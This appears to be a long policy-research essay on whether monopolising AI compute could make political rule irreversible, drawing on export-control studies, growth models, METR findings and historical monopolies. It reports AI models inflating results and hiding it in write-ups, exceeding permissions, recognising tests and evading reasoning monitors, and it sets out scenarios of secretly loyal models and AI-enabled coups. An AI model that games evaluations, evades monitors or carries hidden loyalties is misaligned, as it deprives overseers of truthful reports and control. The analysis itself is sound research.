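Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reported that Chinese chips had begun to run leading open models and to train some. It noted that American controls had coincided with faster Chinese chip production, and suggested that scarcity had encouraged more efficient models. The timing is weak evidence that the controls caused this growth. China had been spending heavily on its AI supply chain since 2014, eight years before the controls, and the AI boom would have raised demand for Chinese chips anyway.

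The reply is that selling chips gives China compute now in exchange for an uncertain delay in its own production later. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's figures support this, since an H200 has about the computing speed of an H100 and three million of them would equal more than three years of Huawei's current output. IFP accepts that limited sales could in theory hold back Huawei, but warns that they would erode America's main advantage. Sales also might not keep China dependent on American chips, because Beijing has been discouraging companies from buying them.

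The evidence favors the reply for the rest of this decade. Despite its money and determination, China does not yet have advanced lithography machines or enough high-bandwidth memory, and controls on those two inputs are the main reason Huawei is so far behind. A monopolist could apply even more pressure, since Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain. The self-reliance argument is stronger for the 2030s, when an excluded country might have its own machines and no remaining dependence for the monopolist to exploit. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) disputes the belief in Washington that the United States can "lock in" its lead at all. To make its rule permanent by denying chips to others, the ruler would have to use a few years of advantage to gain power that no longer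 depended on China's lack of chips.

### Compute in other countries

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The remaining share, roughly 18%, would be about 3.6 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, more than twice what OpenAI was using at the time.

These chips are in many countries, and American companies own some of them. A government could seize the data centers on its territory, but governments would need agreements with each other to combine their capacity. Like chips rented at scattered sites, these chips would be more useful for running finished models than for a large training run. If no new chips were added to this 18% while the world's total grew 3.3-fold a year, its share would fall to 0.5% after three years.

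Other countries' factories could contribute far more than their existing chips, provided that Taiwan and South Korea stayed outside the monopoly.

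## How to tell a sharp threshold from an advantage that decays

Smuggling, copying and rival factories all shrink a monopolist's lead. The lead can still pass a sharp threshold if being ahead widens it faster than rivals can close it. A ruler who passed the threshold could keep the lead despite a few leaks.

### Where the tipping point lies

Let *R* be the leader's effective compute divided by the follower's. A simple model of how the lead changes is:

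d(ln R)/dt = s × ln R − d

The left side is the growth rate of the lead. The feedback, *s*, measures how much a bigger lead speeds up the leader's progress relative to the follower's. The drain, *d*, is the rate at which copying, theft and the follower's own efforts shrink the lead. Feedback and drain cancel out at the tipping point, R = e^(d/s).

For example, if s = 0.2 and d = 0.4 a year, the drain alone would cut the lead by a third each year. The tipping point is then e², or about 7.4, so a tenfold lead grows and a fivefold lead decays.

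| Lead at the start | After one year | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 10.7× | 17× | 69× |
| 5× | 4.6× | 2.6× | Gone after about eight years |

The tipping point is very sensitive to both the drain and the feedback. Halving the drain lowers it from 7.4 to 2.7, and halving the feedback raises it to 55. A monopolist who halved the rate of copying could therefore make a fivefold lead grow, though the same lead decays today.

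The feedback has to favor the leader. If better AI sped up everyone's research equally, *s* would be zero, however fast the research went. The drain also depends on unequal effects. Epoch AI's *keeping up with the gpts* points out that efficiency tricks narrow a lead only if they help laboratories with little compute more than those with a lot.

The model also assumes that the drain stays constant as the lead grows, which may be wrong because a follower that is far behind has more to copy. If the drain grew in proportion to ln R, there would be no tipping point. Either every lead would grow or every lead would shrink, depending on which force was stronger.

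### Whether one country could outgrow the world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead a "decisive strategic advantage" if it is large enough for complete world domination. Conquest is the obvious route, but Tom Davidson explores an economic one in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025).

Economies have recently grown at a roughly constant percentage rate, so a country with eight times the output of another tends to keep that ratio. Davidson thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), together with robots for physical work, could change this. A country could spend its output on more AI workers, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Growth would then keep speeding up, and the larger economy would grow faster. Davidson illustrates this with the equation:

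Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

If an economy's growth rate at any moment is *k* times its current size, an economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches Y₀ / (1 − *k*Y₀*t*) after *t* years. With *k* = 0.001, two economies that start at 60 and 40 initially grow at 6% and 4% a year. After 15 years, the first has reached 60 / (1 − 0.9) = 600 and the second 40 / (1 − 0.6) = 100. The larger economy's share of the total has risen from 60% to 86%.

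Even a tiny lead grows in this version because nothing reduces it. In the next table, the smaller economy also gets some extra growth each year from copying the larger one, until it catches up. The extra growth rates are invented.

| Extra growth from copying | Lead at the start | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5× | 1.7× | 2.3× | 6.0× |
| 3% a year | 1.5× | 1.4× | 1.5× | 2.3× |
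| 5% a year | 1.5× | 1.3× | 1.1× | Gone after about 12 years |

A small difference in copying determines the outcome. In the middle row, the lead shrinks for about six years before it grows rapidly, so a shrinking lead doesn't rule out a threshold ahead.

The equation can't hold for long, because it gives the larger economy infinite output in less than 17 years. Davidson expects growth to stop eventually at the limits of technology, and followers would then catch up. In this argument, even a self-feeding lead is temporary unless the leader first uses it to claim something lasting, such as resources that nobody owns. The main one is the sun's energy, of which less than a billionth reaches Earth. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of the world's output could take much more than 60% of those resources.

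### Trade, self-sufficiency and copying

Davidson considers several objections, the first of which concerns trade. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the countries that produce the rest could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson finds that plausible, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

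No country is self-sufficient either. If America were cut off from the world, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson replies that the loss might be worth accepting. If a sudden break cut everyone's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. A leader could also separate from its trading partners gradually, or threaten a break to get better terms.

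Davidson finds the third objection the most convincing, which is that followers can copy technologies the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar models much easier to build, even though the company published little more than a graph of how performance rose with computing time. A foreign buyer can also take a robot apart to learn how to copy it.

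The leading country's own companies would speed up the copying. AI workers are most valuable when combined with factories, materials and human labor, and most of those are outside the United States. American companies would compete to sell their AI to German manufacturers, for example, and German factories would build the new robots. A government could forbid such sales, but it would lose a lot of revenue.

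Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. A small faction that had already taken power in a coup and used obedient AI to run the government and the economy might make that effort. This is a problem for the claim that compute is enough by itself, because the ruler needs firm political control first to prevent the copying that would otherwise stop the lead from growing.

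Davidson also considers a single company that buys most of the world's AI compute and gains a monopoly on frontier AI. It would control almost all of the world's high-quality cognitive labor, but it would also need more than half of the world's physical capital, which totals about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion of machines that could copy themselves every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. At Davidson's original estimate of one doubling a year soon after AGI, the same growth would take nine years, which would give rivals plenty of time to break the monopoly. Davidson now thinks faster doubling is more plausible.

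### Whether leaks would slow down

The objection about copying is weaker if AI greatly speeds up the leader's research, because people would still spy, change jobs and take products apart at human speed. If AI made that research 100 times as fast as today's, the leader would make 50 years' worth of progress at today's pace in the six months a rival's engineers might need to copy a product. Leaks might also become rarer, because fewer humans would know the secrets and the AIs doing the research wouldn't leave for a competitor. In the tipping-point model, the drain would then fall as the lead grew, which would make the threshold sharper.

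The reply is strongest if the followers have no good AI of their own. If their AI is only slightly worse than the leader's, it can speed up copying too, and copying starts with clues that the original inventor lacked. Copying is already fast when software does most of it, as MiniMax showed when it switched its distillation to a new Claude model within a day. Selling access causes more leaks than spying does, and automating research doesn't reduce a company's desire to sell.

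### How much faster research a compute edge buys

More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast if the two have equally capable AI. The gain in speed is smaller than the gain in compute because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones and can't run in parallel with them.

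These figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so a ninefold advantage in compute would make research about three times as fast.

Suppose the slower laboratory's algorithms become three times as efficient each year. A laboratory working 1.9 times as fast would improve its own by a factor of 3^1.9, or about 8, so its algorithmic lead would grow 2.7-fold a year. This growth comes from having more chips, and it would stop if the rival got as many. Copying would also limit the lead, which would never exceed 2.7-fold if the rival copied everything once a year.

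Labor is simpler, since equally good models on nine times the compute can do about nine times as much work. Parrack argues that the United States could put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker and still have more AI workers everywhere else. If China spent half its compute on research and the United States spent the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for other work. But the workforce stays nine times as large only while the chip ratio holds, so this advantage has to be renewed and involves no threshold. Parrack also calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it by copying models or stealing weights.

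Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. The earlier lag formula, which leaves out feedback, gives seven to ten months for a sevenfold advantage in compute. Any feedback that exists has therefore not yet made the gap larger than compute alone would explain.

### The condition for self-sustaining progress

The main reason to expect stronger feedback in future is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this would make progress accelerate without any growth in chips, staff or other outside inputs. Three numbers multiplied together have to exceed 1:

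return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency grows when research effort grows by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at about 1, because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points, so the third number is 6.5. For the three numbers to multiply to at least 1, the second must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional index point must make research at least about 15% more productive.

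Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive. Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, a compound gain of about 9% per point. To meet the condition, they would have had to become more than nine times as productive over the same period.

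Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true return even further below the threshold, though they also think the return has been rising. The conclusion depends on this return, which nobody has measured well. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates more favorable to an explosion, between 1.2 and 1.9, based on limited data. At 1.9, only about 8% a point would be enough, and recent progress would already have met the condition.

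Acceleration may also stop early. If two steps each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them, then even making that step free would only halve the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of acceleration a growth spurt. They also think AI is more likely to accelerate first in areas where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, than in everything a government or an economy needs.

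An acceleration can sustain itself without producing a lasting lead. If a follower goes through the same acceleration six months later, the gap becomes enormous for a while and then closes when the leader hits a limit. The political danger is the temporary gap. Cunningham and colleagues warn that rapid change could give elites a brief spike in power, which they could use to capture institutions.

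### What experiments show about automated research

The most direct test of automated research had poor results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the human method, in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips and no internet access.

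Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's technique didn't help. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that lucky results would make their methods look better, and their write-ups hid this or played it down. A laboratory that used them would have to pay people to check everything.

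The human method was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but they still failed to match it. So the models had trouble both inventing a new idea and carrying out a known one. This was a single task, and Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

AI can speed up research well before it can do all of it. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

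That is close to the measurement Cunningham and colleagues ask for. A 1.8-fold gain would exceed 15% per index point if the two models were at most about four points apart. But speeding up a script is easy to check and requires few decisions about research direction, so the gain across a whole laboratory would probably be smaller.

Judgment remains a weakness of AI models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on METR's tests of public models. One test asked models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On METR's original tasks, which are easier to check, the length of task the best models could complete had been doubling every four months.

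The best evidence of strong feedback comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, for which it had unusual access to the company's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the company's yearly gain on an internal index rose from about 15 points to 29. METR's central estimate is a 1.9-fold speedup, but its estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how hard it assumes the tests are. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

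Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers, so it evidently thinks its methods would help them.

The finding is strong evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic's lead reinforces itself, because competitors also use AI in their research. The feedback in the tipping-point model depends on how much more the leader gains than the followers do.

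### Whether research runs out of compute

Even a huge number of AI researchers would need chips for their experiments. If testing an idea takes 10,000 H100s for a week and a laboratory has 100,000, it can test ten ideas a week, however many researchers are proposing them.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this limit in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their first model suggests that laboratories can easily substitute research labor for compute, so progress could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. Their second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, suggests that almost no substitution is possible. The data were too limited to settle which model is right.

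Human work could be another limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that all have to be done. AI that is cheaper to run provides more labor per chip, but only more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that still need people. A monopolist with a million more copies of the same model would still have to wait for its human staff to do some tasks.

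A compute bottleneck would make a runaway acceleration less likely, because a monopolist could progress only as fast as it added chips. But rivals would also find it harder to do without those chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they exceed what a developer's compute can use, so a rival that couldn't add chips would stagnate. If labor can replace compute, the monopolist could accelerate on its own, but a rival with far fewer chips might later do the same.

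### Forecasts on both sides

Some of the best-known forecasters now expect faster AI progress than they did before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speedup from AI, which is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, their scenario of rapid AI progress. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. In August, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They define the term roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

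Forecasts made before this evidence were more cautious. In an August 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) gave 8%. These numbers now look too low, since many forecasters did not expect even the speedup METR found. Mowshowitz notes that the prominent researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

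A month before METR's assessment came out, Owen and Bye described AI as still far from automating AI research. Both findings can be right, because a model that can't finish a research project alone may still make a skilled team much faster. But they support different forecasts. If the remaining human work is mostly checking and choosing ideas, and models improve at it slowly, the acceleration could level off at a few times the old pace.

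None of these forecasts directly predicts a decisive lead. Rhodium Group leaves open whether fully automated AI research would give the frontrunner such a lead or have gradual effects. Anthropic and many supporters of strict export controls think it would give a decisive lead, while Jensen Huang and others see it as another step in the normal development of AI.

### Signs that would separate the two pictures

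| What to measure | If the lead feeds itself | If the lead decays |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap, including unreleased models | Grows faster as the gap gets larger | Stays level or shrinks unless the leader keeps adding compute |
| Research gain per point of capability | Higher for the leader, and above about 15% | Similar for everyone, or below the threshold |
| Progress with compute held fixed | Speeds up | Slows down |
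| Time followers need to copy an advance | Gets longer relative to the pace of research | Keeps up with the pace of research |
| Tasks that are hard to check | Improve along with programming and mathematics | Stay well behind |

The first measure is the most direct, but a gap in months can be misleading. A four-month gap is worth 5 points if models gain 15 points a year, and almost 10 points if they gain 29. So the gap in capability could be growing even though open models have stayed roughly three months behind. Looking only at public models can also make this growth harder to see. According to Mowshowitz, the acceleration at Anthropic is much clearer once its unreleased models are included.

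A threshold is also hard to detect early. In the tipping-point example, the tenfold lead grew by only 7% in the first year and would take six years to double. Estimates of the American lead over China in compute differ by far more than 7%, so nobody could detect the first year's growth. Stronger feedback would be detectable sooner but would leave less time to respond.

How companies use their chips could give an earlier sign. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. A leader that expected each research advance to speed up the next would have a reason to move chips from paying customers to research, even if it lost money by doing so. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that independent auditors check the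 figures.

Their second proposal, to limit the share of compute that companies spend on making models more capable, would be close to an experiment. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. If progress slowed sharply under such a cap, compute would be the bottleneck, and a monopolist would have to keep adding chips to stay ahead. If AI researchers kept progress accelerating anyway, the case for a threshold would be much stronger.

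## What a ruler needs besides compute

To make political rule irreversible, a ruler whose lead in AI had passed a sharp threshold would still have to deal with everything that has ended regimes in the past.

### What makes regimes fall

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years. They list four reasons why governments have so far been less stable.

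A ruler needs protection from foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost World War II. Foreign influence can also be less direct. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A compute monopoly would help a ruler spy on other countries, hack them and design better weapons, but a state with nuclear missiles and no AI chips could still destroy the ruler's cities.

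Rulers also age and die, and a compute monopoly alone doesn't prevent that. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, which suggests that most dictators lose power for other reasons. Both can be right, because a regime can outlive its founder and then change course under the next leader. AI might eventually extend a ruler's life or become a successor that never dies, but owning more chips provides neither today.

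New technology can also favor new values. Agriculture probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. A monopolist could refuse to allow unwelcome research with frontier AI. But the monopolist's own AI would speed up change. Finnveden and colleagues warn that if wars and shifts of power sped up as much as thinking did, a single year could bring a great deal of turmoil. A compute monopoly could therefore make this problem better or worse.

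The last reason is internal rebellion. Rebels can succeed because the security forces join them or stand aside, or they can win even though the forces stay loyal. AI would prevent the first only if it replaced those forces and obeyed the ruler, and the second only if the ruler's advantage in force were very large. A monopoly over compute would help with both, but the ruler would still need machines that can use force.

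### Starting from dominance

The argument in *AGI and Lock-in* depends on a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up a lasting institution and give it the means to defend itself. A compute monopoly does not meet that condition. Finnveden and colleagues say they are mostly discussing what is feasible, not what is likely.

Even if the United States owned every AI chip on Earth, it would start with only about a quarter of the world's economic output, and several other countries would still have nuclear weapons.

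An institution that already had uncontested dominance could keep it much more easily. It would mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or escaping into space. In principle, it could assign one AI to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimated in 2023 that eight Nvidia A100 chips, which rented for about $10 an hour, had at least roughly the computing power of a human brain. Eight A100s equal about 2.5 H100e, so assigning one such AI to everyone on Earth would take around 20 billion H100e, a thousand times what chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Finnveden and colleagues think far less surveillance would probably be enough. They are least sure about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do more damage in a highly centralized world.

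A compute monopolist who doesn't start out dominant needs at least five other things:

- AI systems that obey
- machines or people able to use force
- a lasting supply of electricity and new chips
- a way to handle succession
- no armed rival strong enough to intervene

### Three routes to a coup

The Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways advanced AI could help a small group seize power. Each requires more than chips, and two don't require a compute monopoly.

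| Route | What the plotters need | Role of a compute monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | Authority to fill the army or government with AI that obeys one person | Not needed |
| Secret loyalty | Control over how a model is trained, and institutions that use it without noticing the hidden loyalty | Not needed, though a technical lead makes detection harder |
| Exclusive access | Far better AI than anyone else for hacking, strategy or weapons design, and a way to turn it into power | Helpful, but company leaders could also lock out their own colleagues |

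A head of state has a ready excuse for the first route, since many constitutions make the head of state commander of the armed forces. The second route is easiest for the head of an AI company. After replacing the company's researchers with obedient AI, the chief executive could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the chief executive. Each generation could then build the same loyalty into the next, and an army could eventually buy weapons that run on one of these models.

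With exclusive access, plotters could hack an army's autonomous weapons or secretly build their own. Forethought points out that only secretly building them would work if the army had not already deployed such weapons. Every other kind of coup carried out by military AI requires someone else to have bought the weapons first.

Plotters may not need many machines, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, all without modern AI. But those coups also show how often rulers lose power, and a new ruler would face the same danger.

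### AI that obeys

On every route, the AI has to do what the plotters want. Developers have made progress, but they can't yet guarantee that their models will stay within their instructions. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

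It is hard to know how much to trust such results, because Astra can often tell when someone is testing it. The news site Transformer reports that Astra mentioned being tested in its written reasoning much more often than Sol did. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that its tests of the model were less useful as a result. OpenAI found that Astra could evade the systems that monitor its reasoning when researchers told it to, although it was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall.

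Even a model that passes every test could fail many times in use. Suppose a model passes 300 tests without a violation. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true violation rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a million AI officials who each faced one similar situation a day would commit 10,000 violations daily. Copies of one model also share its flaws and are more alike than human soldiers, so a situation that led one copy to disobey might lead thousands to do the same.

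A monopolist would have some advantages in solving this problem. Finnveden and colleagues point out that human-level AI would be enough, and that without competitors the ruler could use slow and expensive methods to control it, such as resetting systems to an earlier version, having several vote, and testing them in simulated crises. The testers would be at least as capable as the system they were testing, so they should know how it might recognize a test. Astra's evaluators can't yet reliably hide their tests, but a monopolist might have many years to learn how.

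If the ruler failed, normal politics might not return. Forethought warns that plotters could take power from the old government using AI that only pretended to obey them, and then lose that power to the AI.

### Force, electricity and new chips

Building robots that could replace soldiers would take factories, metals and motors as well as AI. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour, including its purchase price, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Running a million of them around the clock would cost about $158 billion a year at the higher price and less than $9 billion at the lower one. A rich state could afford either, but robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every physical task.

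Chips also wear out, so a ruler who relied on them indefinitely would need to keep power plants, mines and chip factories running to replace them. In *AGI and Lock-in*, loyal AI does all of this work. Until AI can do it, human workers can strike, and the foreign companies that control parts of the supply chain can stop deliveries.

### Data centers as targets

Armed opponents can also attack the compute itself. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies. The drones damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Six months later, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only at some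 of these sites. Most customers had recovered using copies stored elsewhere.

In October, Ukraine struck three of the six main data centers of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in four days. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* reports that Yandex had regularly practiced shutting down one center and moving its work to the others. But the strikes closed two centers and damaged a third, and the company's cloud service went into emergency mode. Russians lost access to taxis, payments and email. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* adds that Yandex's supercomputers at these sites ran on Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia can't easily replace.

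A ruler has to buy more spare capacity if an enemy can destroy several sites. If the government's computing is spread evenly over six equal data centers, surviving the loss of one takes 20% more capacity than the work requires, and surviving the loss of three takes twice the required capacity.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that an attacker can shut down a large cluster without hitting the chips, by disabling its cooling systems, transformers or generators. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a failed attack on a single component that could have stopped an American company's AI data center for months. Reinforced buildings, underground sites and air defenses would help, but Brookings considers them costly and possibly unreliable against long attacks by swarms of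 cheap drones. If a data center is abroad, the host government might also use its control over the site as leverage in a dispute, and moving elsewhere would be expensive.

Owners can adapt by spreading out their chips. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, describes plans to replace most of a 10-square-mile AI campus with a network of sites across the country, some of them underground. The company leading the project says work is going ahead as planned. Like rented chips, though, scattered sites are poorly suited to large training runs.

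A monopolist's compute would be much harder to destroy than Yandex's, because most of the world's AI compute is outside the very large sites that Epoch AI has mapped. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, notes that most American and Chinese data centers are inside their own countries, which gives them some protection. Still, a rival with long-range missiles could do serious damage, and a ruler who had replaced soldiers and officials with AI would be particularly vulnerable.

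The same weakness could help create a monopoly, since a country could bomb data centers it couldn't seize. But it would need drones or missiles to do that, and having more AI chips than its target would not be enough.

### Compute without force, and force without compute

A company that owned every frontier chip would still have no police or soldiers to protect it from a government. A president who had all the chips would be in a stronger position, but would still be vulnerable if the army refused to obey. The president's AI could read people's messages and break into their computers, but soldiers could still occupy the data centers or the power stations that supplied them. In either case, the owner would need people or machines that would use force just to keep the compute.

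The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 with almost no frontier compute. Its rule has so far survived the deaths of two leaders, with power passing from father to son each time, as well as the collapse of its Soviet ally and a famine in the 1990s. The regime uses informants, prison camps and control over information to prevent rebellion, and nuclear weapons to deter foreign attack. Finnveden and colleagues observe that many regimes are quite stable even though the people working for them don't fully share their goals.

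North Korea shows that a regime can last for more than a generation without advanced AI, but not that one can last indefinitely. The Communist Party had ruled Russia for 74 years when the Soviet Union collapsed, and North Korea's regime has lasted only a few years longer. Irreversible rule may well require AI, since nobody has achieved it without AI. But even if compute is necessary for such rule, it may not be enough to produce it.

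### Whether AI could supply the rest

The best reply is that a ruler could start with compute alone, because sufficiently capable AI could acquire the rest. Forethought's scenario of a secret military build-out is the clearest example. Today, building an army takes many people and a lot of time, so others would notice and stop it. A company with far better AI than anyone else could use it to design weapons and run automated factories, with no human workers to report what was happening.

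In one of its scenarios, the company automates its own research and then most other work. It earns and raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to build an army of tiny drones, which disable key officials and take over the capital.

This reply depends on the AI obeying its owner and being much more capable than today's models. It also depends on factories growing quickly, because a government would have far more time to react if the number of robots doubled every year instead of every month. In the scenario, only the weapons are secret. The government can see the factories and the trillions of dollars long before the coup, so the coup works only if the government fails to act in time.

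Foreign rivals also have to lack comparable AI and be unable or unwilling to use their nuclear weapons. A few thousand drones might suffice to take over one capital, but they would not give the new ruler the worldwide dominance that *AGI and Lock-in* assumes. Forethought thinks a coup in the leading AI country could eventually lead to control of the rest of the world, if AI progress were fast enough to give that country extreme dominance.

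If compute were enough by itself, the reply would have to work for any owner. A president can order the army to buy AI weapons, and a large company can pay for factories. A university with the same chips would have no army, and it would have to earn or borrow the money for its first factory while the government could still cut off its electricity. If the president would succeed and the university would fail, the president's political authority would explain the difference. AI that could give even the university uncontested dominance would satisfy the claim's fourth condition, but no existing model comes close to being able to do this.

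## What earlier monopolies over decisive technologies show

Nobody has ever held a compute monopoly, but governments have controlled other technologies that looked decisive at the time. Atomic bombs, guns in Tokugawa Japan, and typewriters and copiers in communist Romania provide a rough check on the claim that such a monopoly could by itself make political rule irreversible.

| Question | Atomic bombs | Guns in Japan | Typewriters in Romania |
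|---|---|---|---|
| What did the government control? | Every working bomb and most known high-grade uranium | Who could carry weapons and what villagers could use guns for | Who could own a typewriter or copier |
| How completely? | Completely | Partly, since many villagers had guns | Tightly at home, not at all abroad |
| For how long? | Four years | About 260 years | 39 years, with stricter rules for the last seven |
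| What ended it? | A Soviet bomb | Foreign pressure, then civil war | A revolt that the army joined |
| What did its rule rest on? | Elections | A class order, courts and armed lords | The Communist Party, secret police and army |

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949. American analysts had expected the monopoly to last much longer. In July 1948, the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest that was "remotely possible". The CIA repeated this forecast five days before the Soviet test (Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, analysts also repeated it after the test, three days before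 President Truman announced it.

The analysts had put too much trust in Western control of uranium. The United States had nearly all the known high-grade ore, which was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1% to 2%. The American and British governments took control of foreign supplies, and Western countries restricted exports of processing equipment. The CIA concluded that the shortage of good ore would cancel out whatever the Soviets learned from spies and German scientists. But by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Ural Mountains, and Western analysts had no direct evidence of them.

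The analysts did have indirect evidence of Soviet uranium production. In January 1947, a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that it was shipping 30 tons a month of extremely pure calcium, which is useful for extracting uranium metal from ore. The United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Steury reports that this much calcium implied up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but the analysts trusted prewar geological surveys and decided the Soviets didn't have enough ore. Someone who estimates a rival's computing power only from known chip sales could make the same mistake.

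Espionage also helped the Soviets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime American project, gave them details of the bomb's design, and their first device closely resembled the one dropped on Nagasaki. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets one or two years, so perfect secrecy might have extended the monopoly from four years to five or six. Steury lists other advantages, including published information, German scientists and the certainty that an atomic bomb could work. A monopolist could not hide that its technology worked after using it openly.

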